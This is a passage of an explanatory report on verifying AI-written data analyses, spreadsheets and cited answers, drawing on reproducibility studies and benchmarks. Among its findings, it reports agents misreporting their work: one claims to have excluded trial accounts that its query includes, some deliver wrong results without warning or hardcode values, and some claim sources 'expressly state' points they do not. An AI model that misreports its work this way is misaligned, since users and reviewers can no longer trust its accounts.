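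The follow-up also shows that a package list alone makes little difference. On average, 26% of code cells gave identical output in notebooks with a list, and 23% in notebooks without one.

People rerunning notebooks by hand do not do much better than automated pipelines. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) manually ran 19 notebooks published with papers in *Nature* in 2024. They read the documentation, looked for the data and spent up to an hour per notebook working on errors, not counting software setup. Two notebooks reproduced fully, 11 failed because data files were missing, four failed because of package problems, and two remained undecided.

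These failures show that code without its data and software often can't be used for even the simplest check, though they are little evidence of whether the published findings were right. A company's analyst is better placed than these researchers because she usually has the data and receives the code when it is new. She may still need to rerun it a year later, when a regulator or a new manager asks about the figure.

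### Reruns of AI-generated code

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave 100 programming tasks to each of three agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The prompt asked for everything needed to run the project on a clean machine. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. The Python figure is the most relevant to data analysis, though the tasks also included web servers and business applications.

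Missing packages caused only about a tenth of the failures. Most came from mistakes in the code, such as faulty syntax or wrong file paths. Fixing a failed project took 15 minutes on average, or a little under five minutes when averaged over all projects delivered. This adds to the time needed for checking, and the reader has to spend it before learning anything about the result.

Newer agents also sometimes fail at the first attempt. Vangala and Malik's October 2026 follow-up, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave three agents 50 tasks in each of four programming languages. In Python, 88% of Codex's projects, 86% of Claude's and 32% of Gemini's ran at the first attempt. Gemini had succeeded with all 40 of its Python projects in the earlier study, so these rates depend heavily on the tasks, the prompt and the agent's version.

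Vangala and Malik then pasted each error message back to the agent and let it try again, up to ten times. Claude eventually got every project to run, and no agent finished with a rate below 94% in any language. Most repairs took three rounds or fewer. An agent that tests its package in a clean environment before delivering it can therefore spare the user most of this work. But the fact that a script runs is weak evidence that the analysis is good, because an agent can make it run by fixing error messages.

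The follow-up also shows why the user should keep the script and not just the prompt. Vangala and Malik gave Claude the same tasks three times, from scratch each time, and it never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts at any task. A user who asks the agent again gets a new program, and if it gives a different number, she can't tell at first whether the data, the software or the method changed. Having a second agent try to reproduce an analysis can still be useful, but it provides different evidence from rerunning the script.

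### Errors that a rerun repeats

A rerun follows the same instructions on the same data, so it repeats any mistaken choice in the instructions and does not reveal errors like Alex's. How much this matters depends on how often agents make such errors. Yan and colleagues have measured how often they make one of them.

DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plan, scored zero on 580 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks. In 84 of those cases it delivered nothing, which at least alerts the user. In another 405, or 38% of all the tasks, it delivered a wrong result that looked normal and came with no warning.

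The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger models do better, but they still make many errors on DABStep, one of the three test sets, made up of questions about financial data. *DataPraxis* (Jia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven leading models on it. The best, Kimi-K3, scored 72%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. Newer models have since replaced some of these, and the questions are deliberately hard, so the error rate on routine work is probably lower.

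Yan and colleagues also built a system that inspects an agent's operations as it works. It blocks a merge of two tables with several rows each unless the agent specifies how the rows match or asks for every combination. It blocks a filter for "United States" if it has seen all the column's values and they are only "USA" and "Canada". The system also improves how the agent searches its source files, and with it the silent errors fell from 405 to 289.

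Errors in transforming data, such as bad merges, fell from 12.4% of deliveries to 3.7%, but errors in choosing what data to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A bad merge often leaves visible traces, such as 25 rows where there should be five. When an agent includes the wrong customers, the table may look normal, and to spot the error, someone has to know which customers the user meant.

An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for looking at the data. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent says it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them. A reader who counts the trial accounts in the intermediate table will find the mistake.

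Looking at the tables can also miss errors. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models on preparing data from surveys that follow the same people over many years. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. The researchers found the errors only by comparing the data cell by cell with a correct version, which a user would not normally have.

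### How analysts look for errors

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check AI-written analyses. The analysts had to decide whether each answer was right, using the question, the AI assistant's explanation and code, and the original, intermediate and final data. Most of the answers, including the one about November returns, contained errors that a real assistant had made.

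In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts began by asking what the AI had done, reading its explanation or code. Once something looked wrong, they often switched to asking whether the data made sense. In 17 of the 31 cases where an analyst suspected a problem but had not yet confirmed it, they then looked more closely at the data. One analyst realized that a list of Nivea products might have left out the separate brand "Nivea Men", and filtered the original table to check. Others used common knowledge or simple arithmetic. One noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another checked whether a set of percentages added up to 100.

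Reading the AI's explanation first can mislead an analyst. One of the four analysts who got the November question checked the original data by hand, but relied on the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched, so the analyst accepted the wrong answer. Writing down an expected result before reading the explanation would avoid this. An analyst who had written "number of different products, probably fewer than the number of orders" would have had a reason to question the 5.

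The study shows how people search for errors, but not how many more they catch with intermediate tables, because it had no comparison group without them. The conditions also favored catching errors. A practice task had warned the analysts to expect mistakes, and the researchers had prepared the tables themselves, often by splitting up lines of code that did several things at once. A user who wants such tables from an agent will probably have to ask for them.

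The most useful intermediate result is sometimes an image rather than a table. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study cells in tissue images as they used Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own data. All ten checked its work by inspecting images, for example to see whether the outlines it had drawn followed the visible cells. Four of them opened the data in napari, a separate image viewer that lets them zoom and switch between markers, because the agent's fixed pictures did not show enough. One of the four got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The same check would have been much easier if the agent had saved its results in a format that the user's own viewer could open.

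### Checking values instead of code

Many people who receive an analysis can't read code. De Alfaro and colleagues designed Plainbook, a notebook program, for them. Each cell contains a description in ordinary language, such as "count the matches each country played at home and away". An AI model writes the code, which stays hidden unless the user asks to see it.

Plainbook always treats the cells as a sequence from top to bottom, which eliminates hidden state. It also saves all the values in memory before and after each cell. A user can therefore test one cell without running the whole notebook again, in three steps:

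1. She describes a small, simplified version of the data that goes into the cell.
2. Plainbook runs the cell's code, unchanged, on this small dataset.
3. She compares the output with an answer that she can work out in her head.

For the November question, she could ask for three returned orders: three units of product A, one unit of product A, and two units of product B. The right answer is 2. Code that adds up units would give 6, and code that counts rows would give 3, so this test exposes both Alex's error and the version that was right by luck. She can see that the answer is wrong without knowing which mistake the code contains.

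Other tests compare values from different points in the notebook, for example to check that every country in the original data still appears after a filtering step. Plainbook can also use an AI model to check whether a cell's code matches its description. De Alfaro and colleagues recommend using a different model from the one that wrote the code, which is very likely to approve its own work.

So far the evidence for Plainbook is limited. Its developers used it for the main data analyses of one university committee. They report that most steps were simple enough to check at a glance, that the small tests were essential for the complex steps, and that colleagues with little coding experience could use the notebooks. The developers did not count how many errors the tests caught or missed, or compare Plainbook with an ordinary notebook.

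The design also has practical limits. Plainbook can restore values in its own memory but can't undo changes to an outside database, so if a cell adds a student record, running it twice adds two records. And when a user edits an early description, Plainbook regenerates the code for all later cells before running them. Her earlier checks of those cells by eye no longer apply, though she can rerun her saved tests.

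## Spreadsheets with live formulas instead of pasted values

Plainbook shows values and hides the code, while a spreadsheet can show both because a cell displays its value and keeps the formula underneath. A live formula computes a cell's value from other cells and updates it when they change. A hardcoded value is a number that someone typed or pasted where a formula should be, and it looks the same on screen as a computed one.

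A live formula lets a checker trace a figure back to its inputs. In Excel, pressing F2 on a cell shows its formula and colors the cells it uses. The checker can also change an assumption and see whether the result moves as she expects. She can compare the formula with those in neighboring cells too. A run of yearly figures should usually repeat one calculation, so a cell that breaks the pattern deserves a closer look.

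### A revenue forecast in both versions

Suppose a user wants a three-year forecast of revenue that starts at $2,000,000 in 2026 and grows 5% a year. Two agents deliver workbooks that display the same numbers.

| Cell | Item | Live version | Pasted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Growth | 5% | 5% |
| B2 | Revenue 2026 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| B3 | Revenue 2027 | `=B2*(1+$B$1)` | 2,100,000 |
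| B4 | Revenue 2028 | `=B3*(1+$B$1)` | 2,205,000 |
| B5 | Revenue 2029 | `=B4*(1+$B$1)` | 2,315,250 |
| B6 | Total 2027–2029 | `=SUM(B3:B5)` | 6,620,250 |

The dollar signs in `$B$1` keep the reference fixed on the growth rate when someone copies the formula to another cell. B1 and B2 hold typed numbers in both versions because they are inputs.

Her manager thinks 5% is optimistic, so she types 3% into B1. In the live version, revenue becomes $2,060,000, $2,121,800 and $2,185,454, and the total falls by $252,996 to $6,367,254. In the pasted version, nothing else changes. B1 shows 3% growth, but the figures below it were calculated at 5%, and the next person to open the sheet will assume they match. She could find the mismatch in a six-cell sheet by dividing one year's revenue by the previous year's, but if the sheet had forty lines and a dozen assumptions, she would have to rebuild the model.

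A workbook can also be only partly live. Suppose the agent typed the growth rate into the formula in B4, as `=B3*1.05`. At 5% growth every figure is right. At 3% the total is $6,450,890, which is $83,636 too high, but she may accept it because it changed when she changed the rate. Setting growth to 0% is a better test because she knows the answer without calculating. Every year should equal 2026 and the total should be $6,000,000, but the faulty workbook shows $6,200,000. Comparing the formula in B4 with those in B3 and B5 also shows where the fault is.

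These checks show her how the results follow from the inputs. She needs separate evidence to judge whether 5% was a sensible forecast and whether revenue in 2026 was $2,000,000.

### Why agents paste values

Many agents edit workbooks by writing Python code. The code can load a sales table, add up a column in one line, and write the total into a cell. The file looks finished, but the workbook doesn't show how the total was calculated because the addition happened in Python. To deliver a live formula, the agent has to write `=SUM(B2:B9)` into the cell and then have a spreadsheet program calculate it.

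Developers use written instructions to try to stop agents from pasting values. Anthropic publishes a "skill" for Excel files, a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs it. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the relevant instruction, which is to always use formulas instead of calculating in Python, including for totals, percentages, ratios and differences. One example labeled as wrong computes a sum in Python and writes the result, 5000, into cell B10. The corrected example writes a `SUM` formula there.

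Lan and colleagues tested the skill on 200 requests from online spreadsheet forums. GPT-5.4 completed 59.0% of them without the skill and 67.5% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell from 48.0% to 39.5% with the skill, apparently because the skill leaves out steps that a stronger model supplies. The effect of the rule about live formulas is unknown, because the skill covers much more than formulas and a pass rate doesn't measure how often an agent pasted values.

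For GPT-5.4 mini, Lan and colleagues' system rewrote the rule. The new version calls for formulas whenever the workbook should update and allows fixed values when the user requests them. It also has the agent reopen the saved file and confirm that the target cells contain formulas, because recalculation alone can fail to reveal that they are missing. In one run, the skill's recalculation script reported success after finding zero errors in zero formulas. With the whole revised skill, GPT-5.4 mini completed 51.5% of the requests, and GPT-5.4 completed 81.3%.

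An agent's results also depend on the software it uses to edit the workbook. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed formulas, charts, pivot tables and formatting rules from real workbooks and asked agents to recreate them. With the briefest instructions, and by the stricter of two scores, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 18.7% of tasks with a Python library and 33.7% with VBA, Excel's built-in programming language. Part of that gap is unrelated to formulas, because the Python library handles charts and pivot tables poorly.

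### MBABench: workbooks built from scratch

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on building complete financial workbooks from written instructions. The tasks come from two financial modeling competitions and a Wall Street training course. In one, the agent receives a PDF about a takeover of the fictional company Macrohard. It must build a linked profit and loss statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, and calculate the buyer's annual return over ten years. The median reference solution has four sheets, about 2,600 cells and 933 function calls.

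The rubric has three parts. Accuracy covers whether the agent finished the task and got the right numbers. Formula covers hardcoded values, cell ranges, division-by-zero errors and how easily a reader can follow the logic. Format covers presentation, such as layout and number notation. A weighted sum gives a score out of 100, though Yen and colleagues concede that any choice of weights is subjective.

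An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each workbook with the rubric and a reference solution. It passes or fails the workbook on each criterion and reports where any mistakes are. Its verdicts matched 92% of 408 expert annotations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the items experts passed and the items they failed, was 88%.

The judge seems to be especially reliable on pasted values. The paper lists individual verdicts for 12 agent workbooks. The judge agreed with the experts about hardcoding in all 12, but disagreed with them about the final calculations in three. When the researchers planted errors in correct solutions, the judge caught all five hardcoded values and missed both faulty absolute references, the kind with dollar signs. These samples are small. To set up the judge, five experts spent more than 700 hours writing the rubric, planting the errors and annotating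 the workbooks.

Scores fell as the tasks got harder. At level 2, where a task needs no deep financial knowledge, the best agent scored 92.4. At level 4, where recent graduates need help from an experienced modeler, the best score was 72.6. The strongest agents used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Yen and colleagues also inspected the workbooks and found that ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins for Claude and ChatGPT tended to paste values, and that the add-ins did so especially on harder tasks. In one workbook, Claude's add-in hardcoded the entire model, including a 2019 revenue figure that should have been a formula multiplying the number of orders by the price. The pasted values were typically correct, so the agents could do the calculations but did not put them in the workbook.

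One such case was a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows. Claude's web version ran the simulation outside Excel and pasted correct results into the output columns. The judge failed the workbook and called it "unauditable". It needed helper columns showing how each row followed from the one before. Without them, a reader who doubted row 600 would have nothing to inspect, and one who wanted to change a trading rule would have to start again.

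In the other case, the formulas were live and the answer was right, but the logic was wrong. The task was to calculate earnings over the last twelve months by adding up four quarters, and Claude's web version shifted the range by one quarter. The quarterly values were so close that the answer still came out as expected. Suppose a company has earned $12 million in every quarter so far. The right range and the shifted one both give $48 million. If the company earns $20 million next quarter, the right total is $56 million, but the shifted range still gives $48 million.

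Both workbooks would have passed a comparison of their final numbers with an answer key. A careful reader could at least find the shifted range, because the formula shows which cells it adds, but the pasted simulation values don't show how they were calculated.

### Completing and repairing existing workbooks

Agents often have to work in a spreadsheet that someone else built. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests this with 321 tasks created by finance professionals, who removed parts of finished workbooks, planted errors in them or asked for charts. The average workbook has almost 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 594 cells.

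The benchmark reports how many of the cells that needed changing ended up with the right value, and how many workbooks were right in every cell. On financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.7% of the cells right but only 34% of the workbooks. On debugging tasks, where the instructions don't say what is wrong or where, it got 50.4% of the cells and 12% of the workbooks. It was the best of the eight models tested, which did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores compare computed values, so a correct pasted number counts as much as a formula, and they don't measure how easy the workbooks are to check.

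If 90% of the cells in a workbook are right, a reviewer who spot-checks a few will often find no errors.

Comparing neighboring cells does not catch every error. In one of the failures, the agent had to add a debt-to-equity ratio to a model of Procter & Gamble. It copied the debt calculation from the neighboring formula, which was for a different ratio and counted both long-term and short-term borrowing. The debt-to-equity ratio in this workbook should have used only long-term borrowing, so one cell showed 0.46 instead of 0.23. A reader looking for inconsistencies between the two formulas would have missed the error, because both calculated debt the same way.

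In a banking model, the agent wrote textbook formulas, such as equity divided by shares outstanding, but pointed them at the wrong rows. Only 3 of 73 cells were correct. Tracing the inputs would catch this quickly, because the reference meant for shares outstanding would lead to a row with a different label. The agent also broke calculations elsewhere in the workbook by filling cells that other formulas required to be empty.

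### How many errors inspectors find

Experiments suggest that even a careful person who can see every formula in a spreadsheet will find only about half of the mistakes. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reviews studies in which people looked at every formula in a spreadsheet that contained planted errors. Individuals found 50% to 60% of them. Teams found up to 80%, and almost all of the gain came from the errors that individuals are worst at spotting.

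Detection depends heavily on the type of error. By Panko's rough estimates, people catch 85% to 99% of slips, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to a wrong cell, and 40% to 60% of errors in a formula's logic. They catch almost no errors in the design of the model, such as a cost the author left out, which has no cell to inspect.

In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) used mistakes that students had made while building income forecasts, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Other students, each inspecting one spreadsheet, found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. Most of the errors that the researchers could classify were planning errors, meaning that the author had the wrong calculation in mind before typing anything. An agent would make a planning error in the revenue forecast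 if it took 5% to be the growth over all three years, and its formulas could still be live, short and consistent.

Panko also reports that people get 2% to 5% of their formulas wrong. At 2%, a workbook with 100 separately written formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. If an inspector finds 55% of errors, and each error is equally easy to find, the chance that at least one remains is still about 60%. A team that finds 80% lowers this to 33%. The same calculation applies to an agent, though its error rate may be quite different.

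Thorough inspection is also slow. Aurigemma and Panko cite audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam that took 25 to 75 hours for spreadsheets of moderate size. Live formulas make it easy to answer a question about one figure, such as where the 2028 revenue comes from, but checking a whole model still takes a long time and misses many errors. With pasted values, though, an inspector can't find errors of logic without rebuilding the calculation. None of these experiments compared live workbooks with pasted ones, so the size of that advantage is unmeasured.

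Software that scans a workbook for suspicious cells might save time, but the evidence conflicts. In Aurigemma and Panko's study, five students who already knew the errors' locations judged that two scanning tools had usefully flagged them in 5 of 970 opportunities. In Powell, Baker and Lawson's earlier study of 50 real business workbooks, automated tools led inspectors to about 80% of the errors they recorded.

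Differences between the studies could explain much of this. Powell's team mapped workbook structure with a feature that Aurigemma and Panko did not test. But Powell's inspectors also spent only about three hours on each workbook and never spoke to its author, so they may have overlooked planning errors, such as calculating something other than the annual growth the user wanted. Software can't detect those errors, though it is good at finding numbers stored as text.

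### Formulas that people can read

A formula can be live and still be nearly useless to a checker. Yen and colleagues found that Claude's Excel add-in often wrote "mega-formulas", which were usually correct but very hard to follow. This one, adapted from an example in their paper, calculates a company's yearly borrowing cost in a single cell:

`=B1*(B4+IF(B1/B2>4,2%,IF(B1/B2>3,1%,0%)))+IF(B3<B5,B6,0)`

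The same calculation in separate cells takes a few seconds to check:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Debt of $10,000,000 divided by earnings of $2,200,000 | 4.55 |
| Surcharge on the interest rate, because the ratio is above 4 | 2% |
| Base rate of 5% plus the surcharge | 7% |
| Interest on the debt | $700,000 |
| Penalty, because cash of $400,000 is below the $500,000 minimum | $50,000 |
| Total | $750,000 |

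In Panko's inspection experiment, people found fewer errors in longer formulas, which supports keeping formulas short. But he notes the argument that one long formula, unlike a string of short ones, can keep the cells it uses nearby, which should make it easier to understand and reduce links to the wrong cell. He also warns against inspecting only the long formulas. A workbook usually has far more short ones, so they probably contain most of its errors.

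The single-cell version also hides the 2% and 1% surcharges inside the formula. Yen and colleagues recommend giving every such number its own labeled cell, so that a user can see it and change it in one place. Many modelers go further and collect all the inputs in a separate section. Panko doubts that this always helps. In his unpublished pilot study, people made many more errors when they had to point to off-screen cells. An input on another sheet is also harder to understand out of context, and pressing F2 no longer highlights it beside the formula.

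An agent that writes cell addresses in code doesn't have the pointing problem, but its reader still has to jump between sheets. A reasonable compromise is to enter each input once and use a formula to repeat it in the row above the calculation that uses it.

Ranges need the same care. In another of Yen and colleagues' examples, a total covers the sales of Alice, Bob and Charlie in rows 5 to 7. Someone adds Diana's $6,700 in row 8, but the total doesn't include it. If the agent sets up the data as an Excel table and the formula refers to the table's sales column by name, the total includes new rows automatically. A reader can check this by adding a row with a $1,000 sale and seeing whether the total rises by that amount. A row that tests whether the balance sheet balances is also useful, but it would not reveal Diana's missing sale if the same total feeds both sides.

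### Tools that help with inspection

In the Microsoft Research paper *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use "co-audit" for any tool that helps a person check AI-generated content. Two of their examples deal with spreadsheet calculations that an AI model writes as Python code from a plain-language request.

The first tool translates the code back into plain language. For example, a user asks for average monthly sales, the model writes code, and the tool explains that the code creates a new column by dividing the sales column by 12. The user can see at once that the system treated the sales figures as annual. If they are already monthly, she can edit the description, and the system will write new code from it.

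The second, ColDeco, breaks a calculated column into helper columns, each with a short description. In Gordon and colleagues' example, a program is meant to produce a person's initials from their first, middle and last names. One helper column shows the first two initials joined together, and the user can expand it to see how the program computed them. ColDeco also groups the rows by how the program behaved on them. Here one group got initials and the other got a missing value, so the user can look at one row from each group instead of scrolling through thousands of names.

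Gordon and colleagues add that people can also use tools for checking human-written formulas, such as the formula debugger FxD, to check formulas an AI model wrote. They also suggest directing the user's attention to the most likely errors. But they don't report how many more errors people catch with these tools.

Some of these ideas have since reached ordinary products. Claude's Excel add-in can explain a formula and cite the cells it depends on. The MBABench judge gives similar explanations for a whole workbook. In one case it reported that an agent had typed the month and year headers in one range by hand instead of generating them from the model's start date, and it named the date functions the agent should have used. A user with a list of such problems could go straight to the affected cells.

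These explanations work only if the workbook contains the logic. Claude's add-in can trace a formula through several sheets, but it can't trace anything in the model that it hardcoded entirely. Gordon and colleagues warn that co-audit tools can themselves cause overreliance, because understanding a result better does not guarantee it is correct. An explanation such as "sales divided by 12" helps only a user who knows whether the sales column holds annual figures.

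## Answers that quote their sources word for word

Agents also deliver answers and reports in prose, which has no formulas to trace. Usually they paraphrase a source and add a link. To check a paraphrase, the reader opens the page, finds the passage the agent relied on, and decides whether the agent's wording means the same thing. If the agent instead quotes the source word for word, the reader can use a text search to check within seconds whether the words are there. The reader still has to judge whether the passage means the same thing in its context, and whether it supports the agent's claim.

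A link doesn't show that the agent opened the page. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models given the same search results answered from the short snippets alone for between 2.6% and 76% of questions, depending on the model. Of these answers, 6.4% had citations that misrepresented the source, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. A long quotation that matches its source is better evidence that the agent saw the passage, though it may have seen only a snippet.

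*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on AI-generated text that comes with evidence and found that only 13% aimed to produce quotations. Most cited whole documents or paragraphs, so the reader still has to find the relevant sentence.

### What a text search accepts

A search that demands identical characters will reject some honest quotations, for example because the source uses curly quotation marks and the agent typed straight ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of AI answers to medical questions, therefore accept three kinds of match:

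- **Exact:** every character is the same.
- **Normalized:** the text matches once a program ignores capital letters, extra spaces, styles of dash and quotation mark, and the source's own bullets and reference numbers.
- **Elided:** the quotation contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it appear in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two must remain.

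Normalizing is fairly safe, and some models need it. Only 45% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly, and another 24% matched after normalizing. Elided matches are riskier, because the omitted words can change the meaning. If a guideline says "Low-dose aspirin is not recommended for adults over 70", an agent could quote it as "Low-dose aspirin is … recommended for adults over 70", and the quotation would pass. Readers should always look up what an ellipsis replaces.

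Approximate matching has the same weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether the ideas in a research paper are new, scores a quotation by doubling the number of matching words and dividing by the total number of words in both texts. If a quotation drops only the word "not" from a 20-word sentence, 19 words match and the score is 38/39, or 97%. Only a very strict threshold would reject it. The system sensibly withdraws a judgment that an earlier paper disproves a claim of novelty if it can't find the quotation supporting that judgment.

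A plain text search is also more reliable than asking an AI model whether the source contains the words. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation points to the wrong page. Some of the wrong citations that GPT-5 accepted in the hard cases came with a verbatim quotation, and in 92% of those, the quoted words were not on the cited page. Models often added that the page "expressly states" the point. Searching the page for the quoted words would have exposed the errors in that 92%.

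### Five ways to write from a source

Quotation is one of several ways to use a source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines five, which differ in how far each sentence may depart from the passages it cites. Suppose a museum's annual report says that the museum "reopened in May 2024 after a two-year renovation that cost $12 million".

| Form | What a sentence may do | Example |
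|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Only reproduce passages from the source, as search results do | The paragraph of the annual report that contains the sentence |
| Quoted | Put exact passages in quotation marks, with a few linking words | The museum "reopened in May 2024 after a two-year renovation that cost $12 million" |
| Paraphrased | Change the wording but keep exactly the same information | After two years of renovation costing $12 million, the museum opened again in May 2024 |
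| Entailed | Leave things out and draw conclusions, but add nothing that doesn't follow from the source | The renovation cost an average of $6 million a year |
| Abstractive | Also add claims that the cited passages don't support | The renovation cost $6 million a year and attracted younger visitors |

To check the quoted version, a reader only has to confirm the words and their context. For the paraphrase, she also has to compare two wordings, and for the entailed version, she has to divide 12 by 2. For the abstractive version, she has to notice that the annual report doesn't mention younger visitors.

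Worledge and colleagues measured the difference by having 31 annotators, hired online, judge answers to 480 questions. These included ordinary Google searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer to each question and then rewrote it in the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive forms, so all four versions drew on the same passages. The study also included GPT-4 answers with citations that another program added afterwards, and answers from Google's Gemini.

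For each cited sentence, the researchers timed how long an annotator took to decide whether the sources supported everything in it. They divided that time by the annotator's own average for quoted sentences, to allow for differences in reading speed. No annotator checked the same question in two forms.

Paraphrasing a quotation raised the checking time by more than 40% on its own, although the information is the same. The GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards took up to three times as long to check as quotations. They had 3.1 citations per sentence, against 1.2 for quoted answers, which probably explains some of the extra time. But Gemini's cited sentences had only one citation each and still took longer than any of the five forms. The same pattern appeared among sentences that the sources fully supported, so faulty citations were not the main cause.

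The time saved by quoting is less clear for whole answers. Quoted answers averaged 57 words and entailed ones 33, yet entailed and abstractive answers took at least as long to check as quoted ones.

Citations fully supported about 90% of the sentences in quoted answers, 85% in entailed answers and 76% in abstractive answers. The share was 43% when a program added the citations afterwards and 15% for Gemini. Faulty sentences were also easier to spot in quoted answers than in entailed ones. In quoted answers, two-thirds of them had no citation, which a reader can see immediately. In entailed answers, two-thirds had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence, which a reader could find out only by reading the source.

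### Why people prefer other forms

Annotators found the easier-to-check answers less useful. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the most extractive answers to the most abstractive. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors and did not include a yes or no. The entailed answer began with "No" and named the two nationalities. Quotations also fail when the reader, such as a third-grader, needs simpler language than the source uses.

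An agent can state its conclusion in its own words and put the supporting quotations underneath. The reader gets a direct answer and can still check the quotations by text search.

GPT-4 and the 2024 version of Gemini are long out of date, so the shares of properly cited sentences are weak evidence about current agents. The extra time needed to check paraphrases depends more on readers, who have to compare a reworded sentence with its source whichever model wrote it. That extra time may differ in ordinary use, though, because the annotators knew that every quotation was exact and saw the cited passages highlighted. A reader with only a link would first have to find the passage, which would probably take longer for a paraphrase than for a quotation. Worledge and colleagues did not test whether quotations help people catch more of an AI system's errors.

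### Quotations out of context

Worledge and colleagues found that only three of the 1,383 citations in the quoted answers were misleading, and all three quoted the source out of context. One answer about Indian constitutional law quoted a statement from a website that the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The statement was on the page, but it was part of a multiple-choice question that asked which statements were correct. A text search would have confirmed the quotation, but a reader could have seen the problem by glancing at the surrounding lines.

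Words such as "these" and "it" can also mislead when a quotation leaves out what they refer to. The annotators' instructions include an answer that describes how manufacturers isolate lithium, then quotes a sentence saying that "these uses" consume more than three-quarters of production. In the source, "these uses" are products such as batteries, glass and grease. An agent can prevent this by also quoting the preceding sentence from the source and giving a locator, such as a page or paragraph number, that shows exactly where the evidence is.

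How much context a reader needs depends on the claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked facts that an AI system had extracted from science news articles. Some participants saw the whole article, and others saw only the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer. For short facts such as a study's location, the two groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the text, people with the whole article did somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance.

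### From a claim to full support

Even an exact quotation in its proper context may support only part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving fourteen models 222 clinical questions, which another model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every model received the same guideline sections for each question, so differences in searching could not affect the results. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

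In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Its quotation said that patients "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" to reduce that risk. The researchers put every sentence through four stages:

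1. **Claim found.** A program splits the answer into sentences, and an AI model picks out those that make a checkable clinical claim. The aspirin sentence does.
2. **Citation present.** A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it. The aspirin sentence has one.
3. **Quotation verbatim.** A program searches the cited guideline section for the quotation, and finds it.
4. **Claim fully supported.** An AI judge sees only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decides whether they support every point. The quotation covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but doesn't mention 12 weeks, so the claim is only partly supported.

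The quotation also starts mid-sentence and omits which patients the guideline covers, so a reader can't tell from it whether the advice applies to this patient. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims, statements small enough to be judged true or false on their own, would make such gaps easier to see.

The results for four of the models, as shares of all the claims each one made, were:

| Model | Citation present | Verbatim quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported after a second search |
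|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost many claims at the early stages because it left out citations or changed the wording of quotations. Claude Opus 5 copied almost perfectly and lost most of its claims at the last stage. A text search is almost useless for checking whether sources support Opus 5's claims, because nearly all the claims pass, including those whose quotations leave something out.

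Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported its claims less often than GPT-5.4's did, partly because Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which gave each quotation more to support. Even among claims of under 25 words with a verbatim quotation, the quotations fully supported 81% of GPT-5.4's claims and 59% of Claude Opus 5's.

The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking of these two models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test twice, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, up from 37.1% originally. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with two of the researchers on about 90% of a sample of 70 claims. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, lowered both models' scores but left GPT-5.4 far ahead.

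### What the quotations left out

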